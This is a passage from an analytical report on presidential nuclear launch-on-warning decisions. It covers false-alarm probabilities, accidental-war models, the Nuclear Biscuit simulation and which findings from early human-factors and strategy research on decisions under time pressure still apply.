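| 100% | 1% | 91% |

In peacetime, if one false alarm in ten comes from a fault shared by both sensors, the second sensor loses most of its benefit. In the crisis column, the probabilities stay high because the president, before any warning, puts the chance of attack at 1 percent, which is still low but 1,000 times higher than in peacetime. He would find the warning convincing even if the two sensors always failed together.

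American officials have used both "launch on warning" and "launch under attack", and for much of the Cold War the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined them identically. Barrett and colleagues use "launch on warning" for a launch that requires an alarm from either satellites or radars, and "launch under attack" for one that requires alarms from both. They assume that the United States and Russia require both alarms in normal times but only one in a crisis, when waiting seems more dangerous.

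With the assumed values, the president would be 91 percent confident that an attack is real whether two sensors report it in peacetime or one reports it in a crisis. But a false alarm that meets the crisis standard occurs once in a thousand days, compared with once in a million for the peacetime standard. A 30-day crisis therefore has a 3 percent chance of producing a false alarm that meets its standard.

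### Models of accidental war

In the 1980s several researchers tried to calculate how likely a false alarm was to start a war. *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) used NORAD's records of false alarms and a mathematical model of the steps from warning to launch. It concluded that there would be almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real one unless the superpowers adopted launch on warning, and that both would probably do so in a serious crisis. If they did, a long crisis would have about a 50 percent chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

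In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), Barbara Marsh, a US Navy lieutenant, had already criticised an earlier model by two of the three, Sennott and Crissey. They assumed that an alarm leads to war if nobody resolves it before the last moment for launching. They counted missile display conferences as false alarms, which Marsh says doesn't match NORAD's definition. NORAD could call such a conference over a Soviet test launch. Marsh attributes a rise in the number of conferences to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet tests and new rules on when to call one. She counts six false alarms at NORAD from 1978 to 1980.

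A simplified model shows how much the definition matters. Suppose that alarms arrive at random and that the time to resolve one has an exponential distribution with mean m. If N is the expected number of alarms in a crisis and T the time available to resolve each one, the probability that at least one remains unresolved is

P = 1 − exp(−N × exp(−T/m))

The table applies this to a 30-day crisis. The rate of two alarms a year is Marsh's average. The other inputs are assumptions and don't come from either study.

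| Alarms a year | Mean time to resolve one | Chance of an unresolved alarm, 3 minutes available | Chance of an unresolved alarm, 7 minutes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 minute | 56% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 1 minute | 0.8% | 0.015% |
| 2 | 3 minutes | 6% | 1.6% |

Counting 200 routine alarms a year gives a result close to the well-known 50 percent, while counting two serious ones gives less than 1 percent. But serious alarms probably take longer to resolve, which reduces the difference. Four more minutes reduce the chance by a factor of nearly 40 in the first row but less than 4 in the last, so the benefit of extra time also depends on how long the hardest alarms take to resolve.

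If Wallace and colleagues counted conferences in the same way as the earlier model, Marsh's objection also applies to their 50 percent. The figure holds only for a long crisis under a policy of launch on warning, and a president need not launch in response to an unresolved alarm. If we assume that such a crisis begins in one year out of 50 and that leaders launch in response to one unresolved alarm in ten, 50 percent implies a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. Marsh agreed that the policy mattered, and found accidental war unlikely under launch under attack but significantly more likely under launch on warning.

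Barrett and colleagues later included the steps missing from the 50 percent figure. They built a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to a failure, and gave separate probabilities to a crisis, a false alarm, the alarm's escalation to a missile attack conference, and a decision to launch. They gave each uncertain input a range of values and sampled repeatedly from those ranges by computer. They also considered a terrorist nuclear explosion that one side might mistake for an attack by the other.

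In the base case, "Danger Calm", leaders might believe a false alarm even when relations are good. In a second case, "Safe Calm", they would believe one only during a crisis. No evidence settles which is right, because no false alarm is known to have led an American president to the point of deciding whether to launch.

The newer model still uses old data, taking its false-alarm rates from American records for 1977 to 1983 and its decision times from Wallace and colleagues. Barrett and colleagues also treat Russian procedures as roughly equivalent to American ones. If Russia still waits for explosions before launching, as Podvig says the Soviet Union planned to, the model overstates the risk of a mistaken Russian launch. Podvig thinks Russia has probably kept the same basic procedure.

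### The Nuclear Biscuit experiment

The risk models need a probability that a leader will launch in response to an alarm, and no real event provides one. The political scientist Sharon Weiner and the physicist Moritz Kütt built a virtual-reality simulation, the Nuclear Biscuit, to see what people do in the president's place. The "biscuit" is the card that carries the president's identification codes.

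Borger tried a virtual-reality simulation of the decision in a Washington hotel. A siren interrupted him in a virtual Oval Office, and a military aide led him to an underground room. One voice told him that sensors had detected 299 Russian missiles, probably aimed at the ICBM silos, and that about 2 million Americans would die, while another told him about his evacuation. When a general on a screen pointed out the clock, it showed 12 minutes and 44 seconds. Borger struggled to hear over the siren for several minutes before he remembered that he could order someone to turn it off.

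According to press accounts, about 90 percent of the 79 participants chose a counter-strike. This agrees with Kütt's remark to Borger in 2021 that very few people had decided not to respond. But Riles writes in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, the notes to a podcast interview with Weiner, that two-thirds of participants launched, which would be about 18 fewer people.

The two figures may describe different groups or count the decisions differently. Borger, for instance, rejected all the options he was given and ordered a strike to take place only after the first missiles had landed and confirmed the attack. He chose retaliation but did not launch on warning, so a researcher could reasonably count him either way.

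*Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) is a deposit of transcripts of the participants' actions and of interviews afterwards, which are the evidence needed to check the results. Its release was set for December 2025. Weiner and Kütt have apparently not published a journal article, and the archive lists no related publication. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, a partner in the project, says that they collected the data from September to December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, and expected results in 2024.

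The simulation can't show how much the deadline affected people's choices. The programme describes the work as one experiment and two controlled observations, and no published description mentions a group with more or less time. Borger gives the deadline as 15 minutes, as does *15 Minutes to Save the World*, from Kütt's institute, IFSH in Hamburg. Riles mentions seven minutes to decide, which may be the time left after the briefing. To measure the deadline's effect, the researchers would have to give some participants more time, such as an hour, with the same warning and options.

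The list of options is another possible explanation for the result. The aide put three in front of each participant, and all of them were nuclear strikes:

- a limited strike on Russian nuclear forces, killing 5 to 15 million people
- a full strike on those forces, killing 10 to 25 million
- a strike that also hit leaders and war industries, killing 30 to 45 million

Participants who wanted to wait had to think of that option themselves, while a general warned that the country was about to lose all its ICBMs. Borger recalls one aide asking how he could face the country if he failed to respond.

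In a separate survey, Weiner tested how the options listed affected people's choices. According to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, more people chose not to launch when "don't launch" was listed than when only strikes were. Many of those who switched would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. In related research by the psychologist Paul Slovic, the naval officer Daniel Post and colleagues, people who could choose between no strike, a strike killing 100,000 civilians and one killing 2 million became more willing to choose the smaller strike, apparently because the larger one made it look moderate.

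These surveys show that the list of options alone can change people's answers. They didn't include a siren or a president's desk, so we can't tell from them how many of the 79 would have declined to launch if the aide had offered that option. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic (2026) still lists as a manuscript a paper by Weiner, Slovic, Post, Kütt and another colleague on how choice sets affect nuclear decisions.

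In a 2025 lecture reported by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2025), Weiner argued more broadly that emotion and intuition dominate such decisions and that people may form their preferences on the spot. The interviews may support this, but participants' choice to strike doesn't prove it, because the simulated warning teams had high confidence in the attack and some people would retaliate even after calm reflection. The simulation's design may also encourage launching, and one of the project's partners, Global Zero, campaigns against launch on warning. A stronger test would use the same screens for real attacks and false alarms, with different evidence available, and count how often people tell them apart.

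### The dispute over launch on warning

In 2018 Congress ordered a study of ways to give the president more time. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a US government-funded research centre, interviewed 33 specialists and held a workshop and two table-top exercises. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, recommend keeping the ability to launch promptly. They argue that an enemy is less likely to attack if he can't count on destroying American missiles before they are launched.

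They list three situations in which speed could help: answering a limited nuclear strike to deter another, destroying enemy weapons before they are used, and firing American missiles before an attack destroys them or cuts off the president. The first would normally allow hours or days. Only the last always requires a response within minutes of a warning of incoming missiles. Much of their case for prompt use therefore doesn't depend on launch on warning.

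Chambers and colleagues accept that short deadlines make miscalculation more likely, because a president has less time to gather information and consult, but they reply that he can always decline to launch. The Reagan administration similarly said in a declassified directive that the United States should not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but should leave Soviet planners very uncertain about how it would respond. On this view, the ability to launch on warning deters an attack even if the president never intends to use it.

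Critics answer that the same ability creates the pressure to decide in minutes. William Odom, a White House military aide, objected in 1979 that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to confirm an attack on the ICBMs. He also doubted that a prompt launch would achieve much, since many American missiles would hit silos the Soviets had already emptied, and their explosions could destroy American missiles arriving later. The veteran official Paul Nitze called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. The Bayesian example supports Nitze, because a president would find a single false alarm most convincing during a crisis.

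Harold Brown, who became secretary of defense in 1977, thought launch on warning would make an attack on the Minuteman fields risky and unattractive. As secretary, he supported adding a launch-under-attack option to the war plan. George W. Bush, as a candidate, and Barack Obama expressed concern about the policy, but neither ended it as president.

The Soviet Union at first chose to absorb an attack before retaliating, rather than launch on warning. A government commission that considered both options recommended this in the late 1960s. Podvig cites an estimate in a Soviet document that only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. By that reasoning, a country doesn't need to save most of its missiles to deter an attack. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to launch while an attack was still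 arriving, although its procedure still depended on detecting explosions.

Russian policy is now less clear. The 2020 doctrine allows Russia to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies, and a 2024 revision added massive launches of other air and space weapons. The National Security Archive considers earlier statements by Vladimir Putin strong evidence of a launch-on-warning policy. Podvig thinks the doctrine may be meant to leave an attacker uncertain, which was also the purpose of Reagan's directive.

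The disagreement depends largely on what the United States would lose by waiting. Chambers and colleagues call its nuclear forces highly survivable, and in Blair's timeline submarines fire after the first warheads land. The United States could therefore still retaliate after losing its ICBMs, provided that the president or a successor could get orders to the submarines. Chambers and colleagues list losing contact with the forces as one possible source of time pressure in a large attack. If the president were sure that his orders would get through after the attack, he would have much less reason to decide within seven minutes.

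## Deciding which early nuclear-era findings still apply

Both sides in the dispute over launch on warning draw on ideas from the 1950s and 1960s, when the US government paid psychologists, economists and political scientists to study how people would make decisions under threat of nuclear attack. Some of these researchers took measurements, and others reasoned from assumptions. Five questions help an analyst decide whether an old finding applies to a system in use today:

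1. Did people in the study do the same task as today's supervisor?
2. Did they have about as long to do it?
3. Did they have similar training and as much at stake?
4. Did machines do a similar share of the work?
5. Did the researchers measure the result or assume it?

A finding transfers directly if none of the differences between that era and today could change it, as with a mathematical theorem. It transfers as a hypothesis if the same cause seems to be at work today but nobody has measured how strong the effect is now. An analyst can design a test around that hypothesis but shouldn't use the old number in a calculation.

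### RAND's air-defence crews

Between 1952 and 1954, psychologists at the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, California, built a copy of an Air Force radar station and ran four crews through simulated air traffic and enemy attacks. The first crew were college students and the other three were Air Force personnel. The crews plotted aircraft from simulated radar reports, compared them with flight plans and sent fighters to intercept suspicious ones. Newell (1955) explains in *Description of the Air-Defense Experiments II* that the setting had to suit the task and give the experimenters enough control to collect useful data.

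As the crews improved, the experimenters gave them more traffic. The crews kept up by learning which aircraft mattered and spending less effort on the rest. After each session they saw and discussed their results. The experimenters' 1959 account, *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments*, compares a crew to a living organism that adapts to its surroundings, and recommends designing and managing systems so that crews can adapt. The System Development Corporation, which grew out of RAND, based a training programme on the results.

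This kind of adaptation can save time, as a hypothetical example with assumed figures shows. If 90 aircraft appear in half an hour and a full check takes 30 seconds, a crew that checks them one at a time needs 45 minutes. If the crew learns to set aside 60 of them after a five-second look at their flight plans, it needs only 20 minutes. Its average time per aircraft falls from 30 seconds to about 13, although nobody is working faster. But an attacker that follows an airliner's route now gets only a five-second look, and a test that measures only speed would miss this risk.

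The experiments can't show how much each cause contributed to the crews' improvement. Only four crews took part, and the experimenters describe making mistakes and changing their methods. Chapman (1955) adds in *Description of the Air-Defense Experiments--III* that the techniques for collecting and processing data influenced the laboratory's methods. *Simulating Systems Expertise*, a historian's conference paper, argues that the psychologists had to intervene constantly in the system they were observing. In this account, the psychologists gained practical experience of simulating air defence but little theory of how best to divide work between people and machines.

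The crews' job also changed soon afterwards. The Air Force built SAGE, a network of centres in which computers helped operators track and intercept bombers. But according to Volmar's (2019) history of American air defence, *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, the Soviet Union put its money into missiles instead. The Air Force planned 46 centres, built 22 and began closing them before it had finished building. Crews that had learned to tell slow-moving bombers from airliners had not shown that they could judge a missile warning in a few minutes.

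### Cornfield and the ARTFUL trial

The University of Illinois had a more automated system, Cornfield. Engineers developed it from a 1953 proposal for naval air defence, according to *Evaluation of the ICON I (JNS) Control Program* (Murray, 1957). A computer judged which aircraft were threats, chose an interceptor for each and steered it to the target. In 1958 the university ran a trial called ARTFUL, in which people could intervene to varying degrees. *Experiments on the Performance of an Automatic Air Defense System* (Sinaiko and Shpiner, 1960) reports that Cornfield's performance was "generally very good" whether they intervened or not.

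This result did not show whether the defence succeeded because of the computer or because the attack was easy. Sinaiko and Shpiner therefore varied the number of targets and interceptors in a new series of simulations. They allowed no human intervention, so their results contain no human response times. The table gives averages for half-hour attacks.

| Targets | Killed with 3 interceptors | Killed with 6 interceptors | Assignments with 3 interceptors | Assignments with 6 interceptors |
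|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 68% | 91% | 32 | 26 |
| 29 | 62% | 87% | 45 | 40 |
| 37 | 57% | 85% | 49 | 63 |

An assignment is a decision to send a particular interceptor after a particular target. More than half the targets were not heading for the defended area, so the defence could succeed without killing them all. With six interceptors, no attacker got through in any of these simulations.

The 22-target attack was the "heavy load" in ARTFUL but the lightest of the three loads tested later. ARTFUL therefore showed only that the computer could manage without people at that lightest load. In another simulation, Sinaiko and Shpiner sent 60 attackers in three waves, all heading for the defended area and some flying at 800 knots. Nearly a third got past the six interceptors, and nobody tested whether people could have helped.

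ARTFUL's comparison between people and the computer is also weaker than it looks. The Illinois researchers assumed that four runs of each condition would be enough. Sinaiko and Shpiner found that four runs of the automatic system gave much the same averages as ten, but they warned against assuming the same for people, who vary more because of learning, boredom, fatigue and motivation. With so few runs, a real difference between the automatic system and one with human intervention could easily have gone unnoticed.

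The 1960 figures are still useful for estimating how busy a human supervisor would have been. In the 60-target attack, the computer made about 124 assignments in half an hour, or one every 15 seconds. A supervisor who had to approve each one, taking 12 seconds on average, would have been busy for 25 of the 30 minutes. The requests also came in waves, so some periods would have been busier than others. Adding interceptors could increase the workload. Against 37 targets, the number of assignments rose from 49 with three interceptors to 68 with five, because the computer kept searching for better pairings. An analyst can count the decisions a present-day system generates in the same way before anyone operates it.

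Changing the rules sometimes stopped more attackers than adding a weapon. With three interceptors spread evenly around the defended area, an average of 2.8 attackers got through. Adding a fourth interceptor reduced this to 1.7, but keeping one of the original three in reserve over the centre reduced it to 0.6.

The US Army later ran the kind of test that the 1960 series lacked. *Analysis of Manual Threat Evaluation and Weapons Assignment* describes a six-day evaluation of air-defence crews under changing conditions, which was meant to find the load at which they should switch from manual to automatic operation.

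### Edwards on weighing uncertain reports

The psychologist Ward Edwards, at the University of Michigan, studied the judgement that comes before a decision to fire. He complained that command systems with advanced sensors still handled information as Alexander the Great had, by showing it to the commander and letting him decide. In the early 1960s the Air Force paid him to find out how well people revise their beliefs as evidence comes in. He compared their answers with Bayes' theorem, which has a simple form for odds:

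odds after a report = odds before the report × L

The likelihood ratio, L, is the probability of getting the report if an attack is coming divided by the probability of getting it if no attack is coming. A report with an L of 2 doubles the analyst's odds of an attack, and one with an L of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Phillips, Hays and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in complex probabilistic inference*, showed people dots from a simulated radar and asked for the probability of each of four explanations. When Bayes' theorem gave 95 percent, people typically answered between 50 and 75 percent. Edwards (1966), in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, reports a simpler test in which people drew poker chips from a bag and judged whether it held mostly red or mostly blue ones. Even after drawing 25 more of one colour than the other, they put the probability at 80 to 90 percent,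 when it was actually more than 99.99 percent.

Edwards used the term conservatism for people's tendency to revise their opinions too little when they receive new evidence. In a 1968 essay, republished as *Conservatism in human information processing* (2013), he wrote that people's changes of opinion are orderly and usually proportional to those calculated from Bayes' theorem. But he estimated that people needed two to five observations to change their minds as much as one observation justified. If reports arrive steadily, this delays decisions. At one report a minute, someone who should be sure enough to act after four minutes would instead take 8 to 20 minutes.

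These experiments don't give response times for a real emergency, because nobody had to hurry. In one of them, 64 students judged 60 pieces of evidence each. Half played intelligence officers working out how an enemy would attack, and the rest did the same task with coloured or striped matchsticks. With no time limit, they took 53 minutes on average, with a range from 19 to 137. By the end, 63 of the 64 ranked the right explanation first, but most were less confident than they should have been. One student described a confidence of 38 percent as "getting mighty high" when the evidence justified 98 percent.

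Edwards (1965), in *Human Processing of Equivocal Information*, thought it very likely that military commanders had the same bias, although he had tested students. As a remedy, he proposed having people judge L for each report and a computer multiply the results. To test this, he trained 34 students for about 16 hours in the politics and military technology of an imaginary 1975. They worked through 18 sets of 60 reports from radars, satellites and spies. One group judged L for each report. Another estimated the overall odds of war after each report, and a third named a fair price for insurance against war, which was Edwards's best imitation of existing practice.

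When the computer's calculation from the first group's judgements reached 99 to 1 in favour of war, the second group's odds would be about 4 to 1 and the third group's about 2 to 1. Edwards concluded that his method was at least twice as efficient as its nearest competitor, but the experiment showed only that it produced more extreme answers, because no correct odds existed for an imaginary 1975. A smaller experiment, in which the correct odds could be calculated, gave better evidence. The computer's odds in that experiment were roughly right, sometimes too extreme and sometimes not extreme enough.

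Edwards also removed the most alarming kind of evidence, high-reliability missile detections, from his main experiment because of a problem in early trials. After a report showed a probable missile heading for New York, participants couldn't accept that the next intelligence report contained no mention of the city's destruction. The main experiment therefore can't show how people would judge the warning that matters most to a president.

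Later researchers have questioned whether conservatism is a mistake. *Conservatism in belief revision and participant skepticism* (Corner, Harris and Hahn, 2010) suggests that participants don't fully trust what experimenters tell them, and that people who doubt a source should change their minds less. One of Edwards's students gave this reason, saying that a real enemy wouldn't give such a clear picture of its movements.

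Caution also protects people from counting the same evidence twice. *The importance of being conservative* proves that treating related reports as independent is likely to make the odds too extreme. Suppose the odds are 5 to 1 against an attack and four reports arrive, each with an L of 2. If the reports are independent, the odds become 16 to 5 in favour of an attack, a probability of 76 percent. If all four repeat one original source, they count as one report, and the probability is 29 percent. A cautious person who gives each report an L of 1.5 gets 50 percent in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

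Edwards knew about this problem but thought analysts could often ignore it, especially with technical sensors such as early-warning radars. The training tape that put a simulated Soviet attack on American screens in 1979 is a counterexample, because one mistake produced many apparently consistent signs of attack.

People can also overreact to evidence, and Edwards himself found that they did so when it was nearly worthless. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people often ignore how rare an event is. In one example, a witness who is right 80 percent of the time says that the taxi in an accident was blue, in a city where 15 percent of taxis are blue. The probability that he is right is 41 percent, but most people say about 80. An officer who reasoned this way about a sensor that seldom gives false alarms would be nearly certain of an attack after a single peacetime alarm,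 even though the true probability might be 1 percent.

In 1992 Dale Griffin and Tversky proposed that people make both mistakes because they pay too much attention to how striking the evidence is and too little to how much of it there is or how reliable it is. On this view, analysts would be too slow to believe a long series of dull reports and too quick to believe a screen full of missiles. Edwards's conservatism is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about how analysts treat intelligence that builds up over days, but a poor guide to how they react in the first minutes of an alarm.

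Edwards's idea of separating people's judgements from the computer's calculation is also worth testing today. In a follow-up with 11 of the students, some could see the computer's running total while they judged each report. Their final odds moved about two-thirds as far, on a logarithmic scale, as those of students who couldn't see it. He thought they were adjusting their answers to get the total they wanted. Supervisors who see a machine's conclusion first may do the same, but 11 students are too few to show how often.

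### Schelling and Ellsberg on haste and ambiguity

The economist Thomas Schelling, who worked with RAND, asked in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how two countries that both prefer peace might still attack each other. He compared them with a householder and a burglar who meet at night, both armed. Neither wants to shoot, but each may fear the other is about to, and each knows the other has the same fear. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he argued that the worst thing anyone can build into military forces is a premium on haste, meaning an advantage for whoever attacks first or retaliates fastest.

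A short calculation shows why. Let q be the probability a leader gives to an attack being under way. Let A be his loss if he launches and there was no attack, B his loss if he waits and the attack is real, and C his loss if he launches promptly and the attack is real. Launching gives the smaller expected loss when

q > A / (A + B − C)

The premium on haste is B − C, the amount he saves by launching promptly against a real attack. In the table, A is 80, in arbitrary units.

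| Premium on haste (B − C) | Probability of attack at which launching becomes the better choice |
|---|---|
| 10 | 89% |
| 40 | 67% |
| 80 | 50% |

In the earlier false-alarm example, after one sensor reported missiles, a president who had put the chance of attack at 1 in 100 was 91 percent sure of an attack, and one who had put it at 1 in 1,000 was 50 percent sure. With a small premium on haste, only the first president has a reason to launch, and only barely. With the largest premium in the table, the second president is also on the borderline.

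Each side's fear can then increase the other's. Suppose each side's chance of attacking is 1 percent plus a fraction k of its estimate of the other's chance of attacking. If both sides estimate correctly, the chance for each is 0.01 / (1 − k). This is 2 percent when k is 0.5 and 10 percent when k is 0.9. A greater advantage in attacking first should raise k, because each side has more to lose by being second.

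Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who also studied how the United States would control its nuclear weapons, studied decisions with unclear probabilities. In a 1961 article he imagined an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that black is less likely than red, and the second that it is more likely, so no single set of probabilities can explain both. People seem to prefer bets whose odds they know.

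Ellsberg put the question to colleagues informally and ran no experiment, but laboratory studies have since found the same preference many times. He suggested that people judge an option partly by their best estimate of the odds and partly by the worst case they consider plausible.

Suppose a leader's best estimate of the probability of attack is 60 percent, but he thinks anything from 30 to 90 percent is plausible. Let B be 100 and C be 60, and suppose he gives the best estimate and the worst case equal weight. The table gives his losses for two values of A, the loss from launching when there was no attack.

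| Choice | Expected loss on the best estimate | Expected loss in the worst case | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 60 | 90 | 75 |
| Launch, if A is 80 | 68 | 74 | 71 |
| Launch, if A is 150 | 96 | 123 | 110 |

On the best estimate alone, the leader should wait in both cases. When he also considers the worst case, he launches if A is 80, because waiting has the worse possible outcome. If he thinks starting a nuclear war by mistake is much worse, with A at 150, he still waits. A dislike of ambiguity can therefore push a leader towards launching or waiting, depending on which outcome he fears most.

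The formula for the premium on haste holds for any weapon and any period if the leader wants to minimise his expected loss. It applies more strongly to missiles than to bombers, because a commander could recall bombers after launching them. But neither Schelling nor Ellsberg measured A, B, C or k for a real government, or timed anyone making such a choice. An analyst can use their work to find which features of a system reward haste, but not to estimate the probability of war.

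### Holsti and Hermann on decisions in a crisis

To study how leaders behave under such pressure, the political scientist Ole Holsti and his colleagues at Stanford coded statements by European leaders in diplomatic documents from the weeks before the First World War. In 1965 he reported that leaders mentioned time pressure more often as war approached. They also tended to believe that their own side had no choice but that their opponents still did. If both sides think this way, each waits for the other to back down.

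Holsti counted leaders' statements and did not measure how quickly or how well they decided. A minister who wrote that he had no alternative may have believed it, or may have been preparing an excuse. The leaders had days or weeks to decide, while a president may have seven minutes to deliberate on a missile warning. However, mobilisation plans in 1914 rewarded whoever started first, so Schelling's premium on haste was already present.

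Researchers study the 1914 crisis, like the shootdowns, because it ended badly. Holsti later compared it with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which ended peacefully. President Kennedy and his advisers also felt short of time, but they spent most of a week comparing an air strike, a blockade and other options before acting. This suggests that leaders can resist the pressure to narrow their choices, at least when they have several days. But the two crises also differed in many other ways, including the leaders' personalities and the weapons they controlled.

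Charles Hermann tried to separate the causes by experiment. He defined a crisis as a situation that threatens important goals, allows little time for a decision and surprises the decision-makers. In a game called the Inter-Nation Simulation, US Navy petty officers ran imaginary countries while he varied the threat, the time and the surprise. The results supported only some of his expectations. Later researchers, including Michael Brecher, dropped surprise from the definition of a crisis.

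Petty officers playing a game don't face the consequences that a head of government does, and it is hard to say how much time they had. In this kind of simulation, about an hour of play may represent a year, so a player with ten minutes to decide is short of real time but has about two months in the simulated world. Neither figure is equivalent to a president's seven minutes. Hermann's design is still useful because it varies the deadline separately from the threat, which the Nuclear Biscuit experiment apparently didn't do.

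### Unchanged people and newer machines

One argument for using all this research is that human limits haven't changed since the 1950s, which is true of eyes, ears and hands. If a display requires a person to tell two sounds apart, old measurements of hearing are still a good starting point. *The C3 System User*, a 1977 review by Nickerson, Adams and colleagues for the Pentagon's research agency, suggests that outside the laboratory, a difference three times as large as the smallest one people can hear would probably make up for distraction, boredom or fatigue.

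They offer no such margin for decisions under stress, and list many obstacles to applying the research. The effect of stress can reverse as the stress increases, different kinds of stress interact, and people differ from one another and adapt over time. The RAND crews' eyesight and memory did not change during the experiments, yet by the end they handled much more traffic. Their limit depended on how they organised the work, and a crew with different displays and training will have a different limit.

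Modern systems have made the numbers in the old research obsolete. The load that a crew could handle with hand-plotted tracks is no guide to how many drones an operator can supervise today. But automation has changed less than people who dismiss all the old research suggest. Cornfield's computer already judged threats, chose weapons and steered them in the 1950s. Patriot's semi-automatic mode was only slightly more automated than the system before it, according to a former air-defence officer writing for the think tank CNAS (2017). A long-range missile still takes about half an hour to arrive, as it did in the 1960s, and one person still decides whether to respond.

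The five questions are more useful than either argument because they separate the parts of each study that depend on its period from the parts that don't.

| | Same task? | Same time scale? | Comparable people? | Comparable automation? | Measured or assumed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND crews | Partly: tracking and identifying aircraft | No, for missile warnings | Partly: students and Air Force personnel | No: mostly manual work | Measured, with changing methods |
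| Cornfield, 1960 | Yes, for the machine | Partly: attackers took roughly 10 to 20 minutes to arrive | No people took part | Yes | Measured, for the machine only |
| Edwards | Partly: weighing reports, without deciding to fire | No: usually no deadline | No: students | Partly: a computer combined some judgements | Measured |
| Schelling and Ellsberg | Yes, for a decision to launch | No particular time | Idealised decision-makers | Not considered | Assumed |
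| Holsti | Partly: leading a country in a crisis | No: days or weeks | Yes: national leaders | No | Measured, by counting statements |
| Hermann | Partly: leading an imaginary country | Unclear: minutes stood for months | No: petty officers | No | Measured, in a game |

The next table sorts the findings by how an analyst can use them.

| Research | Transfers directly | Transfers as a hypothesis | Does not transfer |
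|---|---|---|---|
| RAND crews | Test whole crews, with practice, as the load rises | Busy crews save time by neglecting whatever they think is unimportant | The amount of traffic a crew can handle |
| Cornfield and ARTFUL | Count the decisions a machine generates under its heaviest load | Extra weapons can mean more approvals; people may add little when the load is light | Human response times, which the 1960 series didn't measure; ARTFUL's good results, for heavier attacks |
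| Edwards | Bayes' theorem | People are slow to believe many weak reports; they judge each report better without seeing the machine's total | The size of the bias in trained officers; any prediction about a sudden missile alarm |
| Schelling and Ellsberg | The formula for when haste pays, once someone supplies the losses | Fear on one side increases fear on the other; unclear odds change a leader's choice | Any probability of war or length of time for a decision |
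| Holsti and Hermann | Vary the threat and the deadline separately | Leaders under pressure see fewer options for themselves than for their opponents | The pace of 1914; any error rate for a decision made in minutes |

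## Changing the system when people are too slow

If tests show that people will often respond too late, the system has to be changed. Under the lognormal formula, the share of late responses for a given spread depends only on the ratio of the time available to the median response time. Doubling the time available therefore reduces late responses as much as halving the median, and a designer can choose whichever costs less.

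Chambers and colleagues list four ways to relieve time pressure on a president deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. The same list can be used to check other systems. The table applies it to the president's seven minutes in Blair's timeline and to the petrol tank from the earlier examples. The tank's operators have 10 minutes to respond. Under stress, they take a median of 8 minutes and are late 36 percent of the time.

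| Way to relieve the pressure | President warned of a missile attack | Petrol tank |
|---|---|---|
| Gain time | Detecting missiles the instant they launch adds at most 1 minute | An alarm set 100 cubic metres lower gives 20 minutes; 6% late |
| Use the time better | Rehearsals and clearer briefings; size of the saving unknown | Training and displays that halve the median; 6% late |
| Reduce the need for a fast decision | If forces and communications survive an attack, he can take hours or days | A spare vessel catches the overflow; 36% still late, with less harm |
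| Remove the fast option | Missiles that take hours to prepare rule out launch on warning | A delivery smaller than the tank's free space can't overfill it |

### Gaining time

If the alarm were set lower, operators would have to either stop filling 100 cubic metres sooner, which would reduce the depot's usable storage, or put up with an alarm during every full delivery, which they would learn to ignore. Halving the rate of flow would give them 22 minutes, but every delivery would take twice as long. Putting the warship's radar on a helicopter means the ship has to keep one in the air whenever an attack is possible.

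Chambers and colleagues point out that in a large missile attack, flight time limits how long the president has to respond, so even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes. They suggest that the United States could give priority to preventing false alarms instead. They see more promise in watching for signs of an attack before any launch, such as unusual movements of nuclear forces or intercepted orders. During the Cold War, American analysts knew the Soviet forces' routine well enough to notice departures from it, but this ability has since declined.

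Analysts might read too much into such signs. Chambers and colleagues think the harm would be limited, because an early warning is meant to start planning, not a launch. This seems too optimistic. A mistaken early warning could lead a president to expect an attack, and as the Bayesian example showed, a false alarm is far more convincing to a president who already expects one. The crew of the Vincennes had also received an intelligence warning before they shot down the airliner.

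### Using the time better

Chambers and colleagues judge that preparation takes fewer resources than any other remedy on the list. Most of the officials who might advise a president on nuclear use have hardly practised doing so. The study recommends regular exercises, with a former politician playing the president if necessary, and a handbook of the decisions that a conflict with each nuclear-armed country might require. It also recommends adding a visual display to the voice call. Preparation mainly requires senior officials' time, which is hard to get. An official who attends only one exercise may rely on it too heavily in a real crisis.

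Rehearsal works best when the signal is unmistakable, like the fuel-damage alarm in the 1982 reactor tests. But it also speeds up wrong actions, so drills that reward speed, like those of the Patriot crews of 2003, need to include contacts that the crew should not fire on.

Plant designers can reduce the number of alarms, for example by suppressing those that only signal the consequences of a known fault, but this may not be enough. If the control system at Milford Haven had suppressed 80 percent of the 275 alarms, the operators would still have received 55 in 11 minutes, five times the threshold for an alarm flood. Suppression can also hide the one alarm that matters. A clear overview of the plant would have helped the operators more.

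### Making it safe to wait

A late response matters less if the system can tolerate a delay. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to keep itself cool for 72 hours after an accident without operator action or mains electricity. Designers can rarely add this capability to an existing plant. A safeguard that only limits the damage may also fail. The tanks at the Buncefield fuel depot stood inside containment walls, but the overflowing petrol formed a cloud of vapour that spread beyond the walls and exploded.

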